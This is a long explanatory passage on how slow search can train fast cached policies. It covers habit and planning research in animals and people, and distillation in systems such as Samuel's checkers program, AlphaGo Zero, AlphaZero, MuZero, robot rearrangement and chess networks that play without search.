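# Training fast policies from slow search, in brains and in machines

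## Search, stored responses and how one can train the other

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, uses a drive home to distinguish two ways of choosing an action. A driver can plan with an internal map, which takes effort but can accommodate a request to pick up toilet paper, or follow a route that repetition has made automatic. Someone new to a city has to plan, comparing roads before setting off. Months later, the same person drives home without thinking, and may go past the shop where they needed to stop.

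Drivers often plan a route at first and later follow it out of habit, and researchers disagree about what the planning contributes to the habit. Planning may train the habit directly, as a teacher's worked answers train a pupil. Alternatively, repetition and reward may be enough to train it, in which case a driver who found the road by accident would learn it equally well. An intermediate view is that planning selects the road and practice then produces the habit.

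Engineers build the same arrangement on purpose. A chess program can compute many thousands of continuations before it moves, and its makers can train a neural network to pick similar moves immediately. In this kind of training, called distillation, a process that needs less computation learns to reproduce the output of one that needs more. The teacher is the process that supplies the training signal, and the student is the process whose parameters change or, in a brain, whose synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) change. Anyone can look up which process trained which in a machine, because an engineer wrote the procedure down, but researchers have to do experiments to find this out in a brain.

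### States, values and models

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward, provides terms for describing both. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a road junction or a chess position, and an action is something the agent can do there. A reward is a number that scores what has just happened, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps a situation directly to probabilities of actions. The value of a state, or of an action taken in a state, is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. A junction that brings no reward can still have a high value because it leads home.

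Here, a model is an agent's knowledge of which states and rewards follow which actions, though machine-learning researchers also call any trained network a model. Search, also called planning or deliberation, means computing the consequences of several possible courses of action before choosing. Cached information comes from earlier learning or computation, and the agent retrieves it without a new search. A choice is model-based if the agent consults a model, and model-free if it relies on cached values or action tendencies.

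Cached values have to come from somewhere. A standard rule for learning them, Q-learning, changes the stored value a little after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, and Q(s,a) is the stored value of taking that action in that state. The agent then received reward r and arrived in state s′. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old stored value. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest stored value among the actions a′ available in s′, and it serves as an estimate of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the stored value; both are between 0 and 1. The quantity in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the reward now expected, minus the reward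 expected before.

Suppose a driver leaves the office, turns towards a bridge, crosses it and is home, and that getting home quickly is worth a reward of 10. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. After the first trip, the value of crossing the bridge is 5. The value of turning towards the bridge is still 0, because the value of crossing was 0 when the driver reached the bridge. After the second trip the two values are 7.5 and 2.5, and after the third they are 8.75 and 5. Value moves back from the reward one step per trip, so the early steps of a longer route would take more trips to gain any value.

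The same rule works on imaginary trips, which an agent can generate if it has a model. The family of algorithms called Dyna does this, using search to train stored values. Instead of learning values, an agent can also train a stored policy on the choices that a search has reached. Expert iteration does this in a loop, in which the policy guides the search and then learns to imitate its result.

### What search costs

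Now suppose the driver hears on the radio that the bridge has closed. A planner changes one fact in the model and takes another road that evening. Kool and colleagues note that a local change in the model can alter values everywhere. The cached values, however, do not change until the driver sets off again. After four trips, they are about 9.4 for crossing the bridge and 6.9 for turning towards it. A fifth trip that ends in a queue, with no reward, cuts the value of crossing to 4.7 but raises the value of turning towards the bridge to 8.1, because that update still uses the old value of crossing. The value of turning does not start to fall until the sixth trip.

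Flexible planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, point out that the burden on attention and working memory soon becomes unrealistic as a search goes deeper. Model-free control replaces this computation with memory, but it needs many trips to learn what a planner could infer from a few.

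A laboratory game lets experimenters see both kinds of choice in people. A participant picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other planet, where the participant picks an alien that may hand over treasure. The two kinds of choice differ after a spaceship makes its rare flight and the participant wins treasure. Model-free learning favours the same spaceship again, because choosing it ended in reward. A planner switches, because the other ship is more likely to reach the planet where the treasure was. People do a mixture of both. According to Kool and colleagues, people who had to hold two numbers in mind during the game showed almost no sign of planning. In simulations of the original game, agents that planned more did not earn more reward.

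Rats deliberate visibly. At a fork in a maze they stop and look one way and then the other, and they do this less after long training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a theory on this observation. In their account the habit system stores a spread of likely values for each action as well as an average. From that spread the animal can estimate how much it would gain by learning an action's true value, a quantity they call the value of perfect information, or VPI. Deliberation about the action pays if

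VPI > R̄τ

where τ is the time that deliberation takes and R̄ the average reward per unit of time, so that the right-hand side is the reward forgone while thinking. The rule assumes that search returns the true value, which Keramati and colleagues grant may fail when the task has changed.

In their theory, control shifts from planning to habit without planning having to teach the habit system. As practice narrows the spread of the stored values, there is less to gain from search, and control passes to a habit system that has been learning from reward all along. The shift therefore does not by itself show that planning trained the habit. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, argue that the two systems cooperate. The model-free system makes the choices, and the model-based system trains it between choices by replaying and simulating experience.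 There are also methods between full search and a bare cached value. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, found that people sometimes use one of these, the successor representation, which is a cached predictive map of how often an agent will visit each state from each starting state.

### The devaluation test

In psychology, a habit is a response that a situation triggers even when its outcome is no longer wanted. Experimenters test for habits with outcome devaluation. They train an animal to press a lever for food, then make the food unwelcome away from the lever, by pairing it with illness or letting the animal eat its fill. They then give the animal the lever again but deliver no food, so that it cannot learn the food's new value by pressing and eating. An animal that presses less has combined the knowledge that the lever brings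 this food with the knowledge that the food is now unwelcome, while one that presses as before is relying on a cached response.

In a classic experiment, Adams (1982) found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses for sucrose pressed much less after the sucrose became associated with illness, while rats that had made 500 carried on. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern with a flavoured drink. In the last stage of training, some mice had two daily sessions and others had seven. After 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had worked for, the briefly trained mice pressed less in a ten-minute unrewarded test, but the overtrained mice did not.

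The test has worked less well in people. One well-known study found that three days of training made responses insensitive to devaluation while one day did not, but three later studies failed to reproduce the effect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many apparent habits were not habits, because a participant who has eaten enough crisps may still want to take some home. They used money instead of food and turned one of two outcomes into a loss. Most of the 107 students adjusted their responses, and the amount of training made no difference. Habit-like responding was more common when the devaluation had not worked or the participant had misunderstood it. People do show habits when experimenters force them to answer very quickly,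 but the same people respond flexibly when they have more time. A participant who adjusts to devaluation may therefore have a habit but be suppressing it.

The devaluation test can also show that a response is cached but not what trained it, because a habit would persist after devaluation whether it was distilled from planning or formed by reward alone. An animal that passes the test did not necessarily search at the moment of choice, since it could have used a model to update the cached value during an earlier pause.

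### Brain regions and dopamine

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is central to memory for places and events. It contains cells that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Dolan and Dayan describe how, at a fork in a maze, cells for places further along the possible paths can fire in sequence before the animal gets there. People with hippocampal damage have great difficulty imagining future situations. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and according to one long-standing theory of memory, it learns slowly, extracting general knowledge from many experiences. Its front part, the prefrontal cortex, keeps information in mind and helps to evaluate expected outcomes. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region of the prefrontal cortex during the spaceship game, people relied more on model-free choice.

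The striatum, which lies below the cortex, receives signals from much of the cortex and helps to select actions. Its dorsomedial part supports goal-directed action, and rats with damage there become habitual early in training. Its dorsolateral part supports habits, and rats with damage there stay sensitive to outcomes even after long training. Similarly, when Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum of overtrained mice, the mice began to respond to devaluation again. *Motivational control of habits* identifies the corresponding structures in primates as the caudate nucleus and the putamen. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* reports that activity in the rear of the human putamen carries information about stimuli and actions, but not about outcomes.

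Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release widely, including throughout the striatum. The firing of many of these neurons behaves like the bracket in the Q-learning rule, rising briefly when reward is better than expected and dipping when it is worse. Dopamine is therefore a natural candidate for the signal that trains cached values, though it may train models too. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cue follows which, without any reward, and found that it also tracked errors in those predictions. In people playing the spaceship game, a signal in the lower striatum that usually matches model-free prediction errors also reflected errors computed from a model. Dolan and Dayan mention one possible reading, that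 the model-based system was training the model-free one. The correlation is suggestive, but it does not show that any stored value changed as a result.

Control can also move from one brain region to another without the first teaching the second. In a plus-shaped maze, a rat can run towards a remembered place or repeat the same turn. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the repeated turn as the traditional example of a habit. The rat's behaviour depends on the hippocampus early in training and on the striatum later. The striatum may have learned from the hippocampus, or the two may have learned in parallel from the same rewarded runs, at different speeds.

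### Teachers that do not deliberate

How fast a system learns is a separate matter from whether it searches. For example, someone who remembers a single successful journey and repeats it has learned in one go without comparing any alternatives. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* treats the distinction between one-shot and gradual learning separately from the one between model-based and model-free choice.

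Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right according to the pitch of a sound. In the rearmost part of the striatum, dopamine tracked how unexpected a movement was, given the sound, regardless of the reward. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine release there as mice chose one side, the mice came to favour that side over the session. In a computer simulation, a learner with this signal alone never mastered the task, because it strengthened its own random choices. When paired with a second learner that used reward prediction errors, the first learner picked up whatever choices had become regular and eventually took control. Consistent with this, silencing neurons in this region in mice had no significant effect early in training, but had a growing effect once the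 mice were getting about 65 per cent of trials right. The reward-driven learner could be considered the teacher here, although it needs no model and does no search.

Four questions therefore apply to every case in which a slow process seems to have trained a fast one.

- Who is the teacher? It may be a search through possible futures, a store of remembered episodes or another model-free learner. Sometimes there is only the environment, which delivers rewards.
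- What is the training signal? A student can learn from the teacher's chosen action, from probabilities over all the actions, from simulated rewards or from a prediction error.
- What is stored? A bare tendency to act contains less than a value, and a value contains less than a map of where actions lead.
- What happens when rewards or rules change? Some students show revaluation, a change of preference caused by new information about later rewards or transitions, without repeating the action itself. Others keep to the old response until fresh experience or a fresh round of teaching corrects it.

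## Tree search that trains a neural network: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described an early checkers program for the IBM 704 that learned from its own search. The program scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as mobility and control of the centre. To choose a move, it usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the positions at the end of each line, and worked backwards on the assumption that each player would choose their best move. It then compared this backed-up score with the score it had saved for its position one turn earlier. If the backed-up score was higher, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. The search thus trained a cached value, the score that the program gave a position without looking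 ahead.

Samuel reasoned that a crude scoring formula does less harm the further ahead the program looks, so the score at the end of a line of play can correct the score at its start. Another version of the program saved positions with their backed-up scores. When a three-move search ended on a saved position, the score there already reflected three further moves. Samuel kept the weight of one feature, the advantage in pieces, fixed. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

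### One cycle of training

Samuel's program stored values but still had to search to find a move. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program for the board game Go, also trained a policy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its design. Its single neural network takes a position and returns a probability for every move, along with a value between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

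These outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples lines of play and visits promising moves more often. Each simulation starts from the current position and at every step takes the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN(s,b) / (1 + N(s,a))

This selection rule is a variant of PUCT. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried move a in position s, and ΣN(s,b) is the total for all moves from s. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions those tries led to. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, known as its prior, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a higher prior and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program then adds the position to the tree and averages its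 value into Q for every move on the path.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search runs 100 simulations with c = 1 and ends as follows.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.536 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.039 | 0.539 | 0.75 |
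| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.167 | 0.537 | 0.05 |

The rule keeps the three totals close together, because every visit to the leading move lowers that move's bonus. B can have 75 visits only because the search has found good positions after it.

The program plays a move, favouring those with more visits, and carries on playing both sides until the game ends. It then has two targets for each position. The search supplies the visit shares π, here 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The rules of the game supply the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

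(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the network's value v. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the visit shares. The third keeps the parameters small.

The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each move and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p − π, which is +0.40 for A, −0.45 for B and +0.05 for C. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so B's logit rises and the other two fall. If the logits could change independently, a single step of size 1 would change the probabilities to 0.416, 0.486 and 0.098. In a real network all positions share the same parameters, so an adjustment for one position also changes the output for similar ones. The refitted network guides the next search, which now starts with B as the most probable move and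 can devote more simulations to later moves in that line.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The search finds strong moves for one position at a time, and the network generalises them to positions that no search has examined. Language models can be trained in a similar loop, with written reasoning in place of a game tree. In iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, the expert is a person assisted by copies of the apprentice.

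### Why search improves on the network that guides it

The loop works only if the search chooses better moves than the network did. In the example, the search's own value estimates average 0.34 when weighted by the network's original probabilities and 0.44 when weighted by the visit shares. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, use the term greedification for a policy change that raises this average. If the values are exact, greedification always produces a better policy, unless the old one was already the best possible. An agent that followed the new policy for one move and the old policy afterwards would do at least as well as before. The same is true at each later state, so the agent can replace the old policy move by move without ever doing worse.

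Looking several moves ahead can do even better. Oren and colleagues consider an agent that plans within a limited set of states and uses the old policy's values for states outside it. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as picking the best single action and then following the old policy.

A network's values are never exact, but search has two advantages over the network's immediate output. It applies the rules of the game to find which positions can arise, and it averages the network's values over many of them. Some of these positions are close to the end of the game, where the winner is easier to predict.

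Search can still make the policy worse. If B were really worth 0.10 but the search valued it at 0.50, choosing moves by the old probabilities would give an average value of 0.22, and choosing by the visit shares would give only 0.14. Later games can correct the mistake, because losses after B lower the network's value for the positions that follow it. As another safeguard, AlphaGo Zero tested the new network after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best network so far, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

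Oren and colleagues derive an update that allows for such errors. It takes a move's estimated advantage, which is its value minus the policy's average, and multiplies it by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² is the variance that one expects among true advantages. When the two are equal, the update counts only half of the apparent advantage. The method improved aggregate performance in a variant of AlphaZero that played chess and Go on a small board, and also in several algorithms that use no tree search.

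### Search as a compromise with the prior

PUCT began as a rule of thumb, but it turns out to approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares come close to the probabilities y(a) that maximise

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ KL(P, y)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from the prior P. The search therefore seeks high values but pays a penalty for departing from the network's recommendation. The weight λ of the penalty is c√N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of visits and |A| the number of legal moves. The exact solution is

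y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, λ is about 0.097 and the solution is about 0.20, 0.74 and 0.06, within about a percentage point of the visit shares. After 10,000 simulations λ would be about 0.01, and the prior would have much less influence.

The approximation is poor when a search is short. If the search finds an excellent continuation late, Q changes at once, but the visit counts need many more simulations to catch up. With only ten visits, the probabilities can only be multiples of a tenth. A move with a low prior may get no visits at all, in which case the target doesn't reflect how good the move is. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution and found that their version outperformed the original, especially with few simulations.

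Another remedy, Gumbel AlphaZero, changes how the search spends its simulations. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that the program draws a set of different candidate moves, divides its simulations among them and drops the weaker ones in stages until one remains. The training target combines the search's values for the moves it tried with the value network's estimates for the rest. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method provably improves on the prior, which is unusual among tree searches.

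### Search against reward alone in Hex

A network can also learn from wins and losses without any search, so it is not obvious that learning from search adds much. Anthony and colleagues tested this with Hex on a nine-by-nine board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones.

Two networks were trained on 100,000 decisions made by a plain search, which used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. One learned only which move the search had chosen, and the other learned the visit shares, meaning the share of simulations that went to each move. Both failed to predict the search's choice about 47 per cent of the time, but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can concentrate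 on the decisions where a mistake does more harm.

The researchers then had the network play, and ran the search on another 300,000 positions from those games to get its recommendations. This addressed distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations a student was trained on and those its own actions lead to. The network gained a further 120 points. Playing without search, it won 87 of 162 games against the search that had trained it.

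The network also made the search much stronger. A search that used it won 97 per cent of games against the plain search, although each simulation took twice as long. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search produced a win rate of only 56 per cent.

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with training on reward alone, using REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes moves more probable if they came from games that ended in a win. Both methods started from the same trained network. On average over five runs, expert iteration reached stronger policies with fewer network evaluations, and it improved steadily from one iteration to the next. The researchers attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so does not produce plans that work only against the current opponent. Counting network evaluations leaves out the computation used for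 the search's random playouts, which favours expert iteration somewhat, and the test covers one game on a small board. Still, the experiment shows that training on the results of search can have advantages over training on reward alone.

Networks from late in training were also clearly stronger than the searches from earlier in training. The finished program, with 10,000 simulations per move, won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when MoHex ran the same number, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, was not available for a match.

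### From Go to chess and unknown rules

Training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 100,000 times as much computation as training the Hex program. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and was given only the rules. Over three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations and about 0.4 seconds per move. To stop the search from ignoring moves to which the network gave low probability, the program replaced a quarter of each move's prior probability at the root of the tree with random noise.

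After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it defeated that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had first learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0. Search was still important at the end of training, when the network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

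Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. One plausible reason is that the quality of a collection of human games is fixed, while AlphaGo Zero's search improves along with the network. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are forced sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

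AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, changed the value from a probability of winning to an expected result, because chess games can end in draws. They also dropped the 55 per cent test and used the latest network for every new self-play game. They trained a separate network for each of the three games, for 700,000 steps. The self-play games were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

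In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading program with a hand-designed evaluation, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 games out of 100 against the shogi program Elmo, losing eight, and 60 out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. During the chess match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Apparently, a well-trained network can replace much of the search by directing the rest to the right places. But these matches compared whole programs, so unlike the comparison with REINFORCE in Hex, they do not measure how much of the program's strength came from search during training.

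Both programs needed the rules of the game to work out what would follow each move, but DeepMind's MuZero learns a model instead. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, and another predicts the next list and the reward from that list and a proposed action. A third part produces a policy and a value from any such list, so MCTS can run entirely inside the model. In training, the program follows five steps of real play and adjusts all three parts together to bring their predictions closer to the rewards, the visit shares and estimates of the eventual outcome. The list only has to support these predictions, so it does not have to contain a picture of the board.

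The search that trains MuZero's network can therefore be wrong about what an action leads to, as well as about how good the result is. Even so, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) found that in Ms. Pacman, choosing actions with search worked better throughout training than choosing them with the network alone. Longer searches helped much more in Go, where exact calculation matters more. A later version, MuZero Unplugged, reanalyzes old games with its current search, so the same experience can supply better training targets as the program improves.

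### Robots that search during training

A robot arm has infinitely many ways to pick up a cup and put it down, so a search cannot list all of its options as it can in chess. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted expert iteration to tasks such as packing a shelf. Their system, DISCO, starts with a policy trained on 1,776 examples of moving a single object and on no complete tasks. The policy proposes ways of grasping and placing objects, and MCTS tries them in a physics simulator. The search adds proposals at a state only while their number is below kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits to that state and k and α are constants. MCTS visits promising states more often, so those states get more options.

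Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DISCO trains its policy on every action that proved physically possible, whether or not it led to success. A separate value network learns what fraction of the lines explored after each action completed the task. In one stacking task, only placing a mug first led to success, because the mug supported a later object. The search gave that action a value of 0.99, against 0.75 for the alternatives. Once trained, the robot needs no simulator. It draws several actions from the policy and carries out the one with the highest learned value, so it compares alternatives without searching through their consequences.

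Saha and colleagues trained the system on 50 shelf-packing layouts and tested it on 15 new ones. It completed 80 per cent of the new tasks, compared with 20 per cent for a reinforcement-learning method that had the same starting examples and reward but no tree search. Without the value network, the policy's success rate rose from 13.3 to 20.0 and then 46.7 per cent over two rounds of distillation, so distillation had transferred some of the benefit of search to the policy. Evidence from a real robot is still limited. The system packed a shelf in two of three trials and cleared a table in one of three, while the initial policy failed all six. The search for shelf packing took 47.7 hours on one graphics card. The search depends on the accuracy of the simulator and on an initial policy that proposes workable actions often enough.

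*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied that last requirement in a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. The expert is simpler than MCTS. It draws 100 actions from the policy, simulates the beginning of each, and carries out the one with the best combination of simulated reward and estimated future value. The policy and value network then learn from the resulting behaviour on 1,000 new problems, and the cycle repeats.

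If the 100 proposals are almost identical, the search has little to choose from. Chew Chia and colleagues compared two initial policies, each trained on 370,000 examples from the same planning program. One was trained on a single action per situation and tended to propose the same grasp every time. The other was trained on ten alternative actions per situation, but fewer situations. Over rounds of expert iteration, the more varied policy completed its tasks faster, while the less varied one succeeded more often but hardly increased the number of boxes it moved per hour. Collecting the alternatives took about 30 times as much computation. Even the varied policy's success rate fell slightly in later rounds, which the researchers attribute to imperfect distillation and a gradual loss of variety.

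## Chess networks that play without search

AlphaGo Zero's network can play Go without the search that trained it, by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. The drop in strength, 2,130 Elo points, roughly measures how much of the search the network has failed to learn. If the Elo formula held over a gap this wide, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

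A smaller drop without search can mean that the network has absorbed more of the benefits of search, or only that search had less to offer. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* leaves both possibilities open. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger when it searched for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Across 57 Atari games, scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations, and the trained network did well even without search. The paper suggests that the policy had internalised the benefits of search, but also that MuZero's learned model may be less accurate for Atari games, which would make long searches less useful. In Ms. Pacman, search improved play throughout training and also seems to have provided good training targets. The same network trained by Q-learning learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score,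 although it had to play without search and MuZero did not.

### A network trained on Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network can learn from a conventional chess program. They had the program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without working out the position that would follow.

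Memory alone can't explain how well the network played, because nearly every chess game soon reaches positions that are not in any collection. The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 test puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for its teacher, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles started from a position in the training data.

In fast games on Lichess, the network was rated 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, so the network need not finish the game. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also exploit an occasional tactical mistake more reliably than people do. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks master-level because nobody has tested them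 at slow time controls. The comparison with the network's teacher, Stockfish, is more reliable. In a tournament among programs, on a scale that fixes the network's rating at 2299, Stockfish reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move.

The network sometimes drew games that it should have won. In its training data every forced win counts as 100 per cent, so a checkmate in three moves scores no better than one in five. It also carries no plan over from one move to the next, so it may switch between different ways of winning and never complete any of them. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish when the network scored its five best moves above 99 per cent. If its evaluation agreed, Stockfish selected one of the five. The published ratings therefore include a little search in positions that were already won.

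### Networks trained on visit shares

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer for it that represents each of the 64 squares separately. They trained a 191-million-parameter version to predict the share of search visits each move received and the game's result, using games in which an earlier Leela network had searched 600 positions per move. In preliminary experiments, students reached almost the same strength whether the teacher's searches had used a network of the student's design or an older one, so the teacher's strength seems to matter more than its network's design.

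Chessformer can play without tree search in two ways. It can play the move its policy ranks first, which takes one run of the network. Or it can run the network on the position after each legal move and play the move with the best value, which amounts to a search one move deep. The table compares these methods with a full search. The ratings come from tournaments run by Ruoss and colleagues and by Monroe and colleagues, and the percentages are the share of puzzles solved.

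| Network | Policy alone | Value after each legal move | MCTS with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela, earlier network | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |
| Chessformer | 2374 (93.5%) | 2466 (97.2%) | not reported |

Chessformer's policy outperformed the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues while using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Looking one move ahead still improves play, by 215 points for AlphaZero, 126 for the earlier Leela network and 92 for Chessformer. The stronger policies gain less, but none has learned everything that even this shortest search provides, so each network's value output contains information that its policy doesn't use.

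### Two mismatches between teacher and student

Miłosz and colleagues argue that training a network to imitate search prepares it poorly for playing without search. Their first reason is that visit shares, the training target, are only a noisy guide to the move that gives a player without search the best chance of winning. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force, but only if the player finds four difficult moves in a row. A program that searches will find them. A network that finds each one 80 per cent of the time will complete the sequence in only 41 per cent of games, so it would do better with a quiet move that wins 60 per cent of the time. But a network trained to imitate the search will play the sacrifice anyway.

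Their second reason is distribution shift. The training games come from a player that searches, whereas the student's own weaker moves lead to other positions. Even a student that plays an acceptable move 95 per cent of the time gets through 40 moves without a lapse in only about 13 per cent of games. After a lapse, it may face kinds of positions that its teacher never faced. In the Hex experiment, Anthony and colleagues addressed this by running the search on positions from the network's own games. Language models can similarly learn from a teacher's corrections to text they have written.

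Miłosz and colleagues removed the search altogether. They took the Leela network that matches the Chessformer described above and fine-tuned it, meaning that they gave a finished network some further training. It played 1,024 games against itself at a time, for 2,000 training steps, using only its immediate policy. After each move they calculated an advantage:

A(s,a) = [1 − v(s′)] − v(s)

Here v(s) is the expected score for the player to move, counting a draw as half a win. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the first player's expected score is 1 − v(s′). If v(s) is 0.55 and v(s′) is 0.35, the advantage is 0.65 − 0.55 = +0.10, and training makes the move more probable. The advantage is a reward prediction error with no reward until the end of the game. This stage therefore trains the policy on the network's own value estimates, corrected by the results of games, without search.

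Training of this kind can reinforce whatever the policy already prefers until it plays nothing else. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty,

β Σ π₀(a) log[π₀(a) / π(a)]

where π₀ is the original policy, π the new one and β the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows sharply if the new policy abandons a move that the original considered promising. Without any such restraint, the fine-tuned network put 99.9 per cent of its probability on a single sequence of four opening moves. The original needed about 22,000 different sequences to account for 95 per cent.

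Fine-tuning raised accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent and accuracy on forced mates in four from 77 to 81 per cent. The same network gained only 11.7 Elo points (±8.3). A version that sampled its moves differently in training gained 16.6 points but had slightly lower puzzle accuracy. Because the researchers compared many versions and trained each only once, the best figures are probably partly due to luck.

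As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same network directly on puzzle solutions, leaving out the test puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8 per cent, the largest gain in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points. Against the original network it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, because the puzzles did not come from the network's own games. A puzzle also nearly always has one outstanding move, while most positions in a real game have no such move. The control also differed from the other versions in its training method, so the choice of positions may not explain the whole loss. Still, the result shows that a student can become better at reproducing correct answers while becoming much worse at the task as a whole.

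### Why only near misses were recovered

In the puzzle test, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions. The fine-tuned network corrected 1,595 of these mistakes. Whether it corrected a mistake depended strongly on how much probability the original network had given to the right move.

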